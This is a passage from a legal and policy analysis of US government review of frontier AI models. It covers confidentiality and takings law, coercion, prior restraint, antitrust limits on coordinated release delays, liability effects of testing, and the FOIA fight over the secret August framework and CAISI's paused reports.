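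CAISI's own results are a harder case, because a score CAISI produces on a hacking test isn't obviously information obtained from the developer, even if the developer wouldn't want it published. If the test was done under a CRADA, NIST could protect the results for up to five years. Otherwise it might need another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

The Constitution may also entitle a company to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to disclose its safety data and use it when considering rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that taking them can require payment. But the outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto could reasonably rely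 on that guarantee. After 1978, the statute specified how the agency could use and disclose the data, so a company that applied to sell a pesticide accepted those terms.

A developer that shares a model today under a written promise of secrecy is in a similar legal position to Monsanto in 1975. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress would tell developers in advance that they must publish CAISI's findings, which would put them in a position closer to Monsanto's in 1979. Lawmakers could therefore require a good deal of publication without compensating developers, as long as they changed the rules before developers shared anything.

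Compensation is a poor remedy for a leaked model, however, because it may take years to arrive and cannot make the weights secret again. Physical security protects developers better. Under the August framework, submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments that log access in detail (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

### When a request becomes coercion

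Officials may ask companies for favours and try to persuade them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not threaten a company in order to punish or suppress speech they dislike. Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on its violations if it stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and legal power, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

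Jeffrey Kessler's July warning to companies that don't follow the path in the June order has several of these features. He runs the office that administers export controls, which Lutnick had used against Anthropic a month earlier.

But *Vullo* protects speech. If a developer quietly refused a two-week test and the Commerce Department punished it, the company would have to explain what view the government was trying to suppress. It would have a better case if it had publicly criticised the administration first.

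Anthropic has made a related argument in challenging the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reports that, in July, a federal judge in California appeared to doubt that the government had acted on a credible threat rather than in retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. But a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, warning that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

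It could have made a similar claim about the Fable 5 letter. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the claim a little, because it suggests the administration worried about capable models regardless of who made them.

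OpenAI would have had more trouble suing over that request. Courts usually review an agency's final decisions, and a phone call asking for a limited launch may not be one. By agreeing, OpenAI also made it harder to prove that the government caused the delay. Outsiders can't easily sue either. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs lacked standing because they couldn't tie their injuries to particular officials' pressure on social media companies.

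*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view of the June order. These critics may well be right about how the system works in practice, but a judge would still want to know which legal right it violated.

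### Whether delaying a model restrains speech

American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. A compulsory review that delayed a model's release would be hard to defend in court if releasing a model is a form of speech, but much easier to defend if a model is more like a machine.

Older cases about software support arguments on both sides. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on a program for unlocking DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

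Model weights are harder to call speech than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading them. The answers a model writes look much more like speech, but at an early stage of a 2025 case against Character Technologies, a Florida judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The government's reason for the delay would matter too. If officials hold back a model because it can break into a power company's network on its own, their concern is about conduct. They would need a much stronger justification to hold it back because it explains how networks work, since that is much closer to censoring information.

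Even if models are speech, some government reviews could survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing scheme and listed the safeguards such a scheme needs. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep the film off screens, and carry the burden of proof there. The emergency order in Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, with its 72-hour limit and court review, resembles this design. An open-ended request from the White House has none of these safeguards, but it isn't formally an order.

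Users might sue if developers won't. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asks who outside the AI companies has standing, meaning an injury direct enough for a court to hear their case. Legion is a plausible example because it had paid for a model and lost access to it. Its complaint also argued that Fable 5's output counts as informational material, which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. But that exemption is in a different statute from the one Commerce relied on.

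### Rivals who agree to wait

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Writing common safety standards is usually lawful, because standards can help customers compare products and needn't reduce competition. Agreeing on when to release models carries far more legal risk. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to launch new models before March, customers would lose the benefit of competition among the three companies until then.

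A sincere safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they said price-cutting would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. The coordinated slowdown in Demis Hassabis's proposal would face this problem if companies arranged it among themselves.

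A standards body can also break the law in less obvious ways. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit, a competing product, out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court upheld the leading steel producer's liability to a plastic-conduit maker. SAFA could face a similar lawsuit if its three founders, without a good safety reason, wrote a rule that open-weight developers couldn't meet. A 2004 law reduces the damages a standards organisation may have to pay if its process is open and balanced, but a body run by three companies might not qualify.

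Encouragement from officials isn't by itself a defence to an antitrust charge. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees knew of it and tacitly approved. The same rule would apply to an informal deal made at the White House. The accord's December deadlines are much less risky, because hiring an auditor by a common date doesn't keep any product off the market.

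Companies that want to coordinate releases can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Act would be a much safer legal basis than the accord for jointly delaying dangerous models.

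### What a test does to liability

If a model helps someone attack a hospital, its developer may want to tell a court that CAISI tested it. How much that would help its defense depends on what the test required. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a medical device, which took regulators an average of 1,200 hours, blocked many state lawsuits over the device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it held that a lighter review, which averaged about 20 hours, did not block such lawsuits, because regulators had checked only that the device was similar to one already on sale.

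CAISI's tests would give even less protection than the lighter review, because they have no pass mark and no law requires them. A jury could still hear about them as evidence that the developer took care.

The evidence could also hurt the developer. If CAISI reported a flaw and the company released the model without fixing it, lawyers for people harmed by the flaw could use the report to show that the company knew about it. This risk gives companies a reason to fix what testers find, but it might also lead some to ask for results by phone to avoid a written record. If the report were classified, the government could try to keep it out of court, and if it succeeded, neither side could rely on it.

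Victims would struggle to sue CAISI for missing a danger. The law that allows negligence suits against the federal government excludes claims based on most policy judgements by officials or on misleading statements.

Government testing doesn't protect a company from later government action either. Officials forced Fable 5 offline after reportedly raising no objection to its launch date. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) complains that they had "reviewed and cleared" the model, but "cleared" is too strong a word for not objecting. A company could easily make the same mistake if an agency tests its model and raises no concerns.

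### A rulebook that small developers can't read

The August framework is secret from most of the companies it might affect. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that companies not invited to the 4 August briefing lacked information about it. Nolan cites reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. But someone who knew what officials had told the companies complained to Nolan that both terms lacked a clear definition.

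A vague definition is a nuisance for a large developer that talks to the White House every week, but a small one may have to decide whether to spend money on a launch without knowing if officials will ask for 30 days with the model first. Open-weight developers appear to be outside the review, but according to Nolan, they fear that the framework could push customers towards closed models with what looks like government approval.

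To make the framework's text public, Protect Democracy requested it under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Tom Chavez, a start-up investor, and Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, filed statements in support (Chavez, 2026, *Declaration of Tom Chavez*; Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026) wrote for the group that businesses were "making irreversible commitments under rules they cannot see". They also argued that the June order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the framework's other terms, such as how officials choose trusted partners, should be public.

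The government gave its answer on 30 October, when it withheld all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September. But the government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

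| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

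Outsiders can learn more from the list than officials may have intended. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed procedures unless they are in other documents. The 28 messages are the best official evidence that the government was clearing companies' customers by name. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, and the last more than six weeks after officials finished the framework.

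Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority, and the government cited only the draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the June order. Officials may have other legal advice that the search missed or the narrowed request didn't cover. If they don't, the review has very little written legal support.

Some of the government's grounds look weak. The exemption for internal deliberation protects advice that officials give before a decision, but this framework is a finished policy. Officials also showed it to AI companies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged with outsiders as internal when those outsiders were pursuing their own interests.

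The national security ground is harder to challenge, because judges usually defer to officials on classification. But if the framework is classified, everyone at the August briefing should have had a security clearance, and nobody has confirmed that they did. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that allies would also like to read the text to learn whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had to learn the White House's position in September from events.

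### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its results. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

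CAISI was to keep testing and share its findings within the government. Some officials told the Journal that the June order gave a new group work CAISI already did, so the pause may have been partly about who was in charge.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed to CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which had helped American businesses decide what to avoid. Hiding such reports seems unlikely to protect American secrets, since anyone can download and test those models.

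The pause seems to have been only partial. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the centre had no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of AISI's. Members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August.

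A tester that doesn't publish its findings has trouble defending itself. When Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised Fable 5's safeguards, the public had to take the company's word for it. CAISI also couldn't publicly correct a developer that quoted its findings selectively.

### What needs to stay secret

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, which can reveal weapons secrets and lose their value once models have trained on them. Results can also be dangerous to publish for a while. If officials announced that a new model could break into a certain banking system, thieves would know where to look before the bank had fixed it.

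Officials also have reasonable grounds to hide the threshold. If it were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the level that makes a model "covered", and a foreign government would learn which abilities worry the NSA. But secrecy also prevents honest companies from planning. Officials could publish a rough description of the abilities they look for and keep the tasks and scores secret.

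It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from the ordinary terms of participation, such as how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, whether a company can appeal, and what officials may do with its information. Banks and drug companies can read rules like these for their own regulators. If the seven pages mix these terms with real secrets, the government could still black out the secrets and release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it couldn't separate any part for release.

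Whether to keep the names of trusted partners secret is a harder question. A list of hospitals and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest anyone who wanted to steal that access, and companies consider their customer lists private. But if the names are secret, a firm that officials passed over can't tell whether they had a security reason or preferred its competitor.

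The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, has a sensible answer to this problem. In October, its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The partners' names could stay secret. A regional water company could then check whether it qualified, and if officials turned it down, it would at least know which criterion to ask about.

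The NSA would both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. The Federation's other proposal is that the Defense Department bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

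That would probably catch some mistakes in the tests but do less for public confidence, because the assessors would be checking classified work for a department that already pays them, and the public might never see their conclusions. With little effort, the department could improve the plan by having each assessor publish a short unclassified statement of which tests it examined, how long it spent on them, and whether it disagreed with the NSA.
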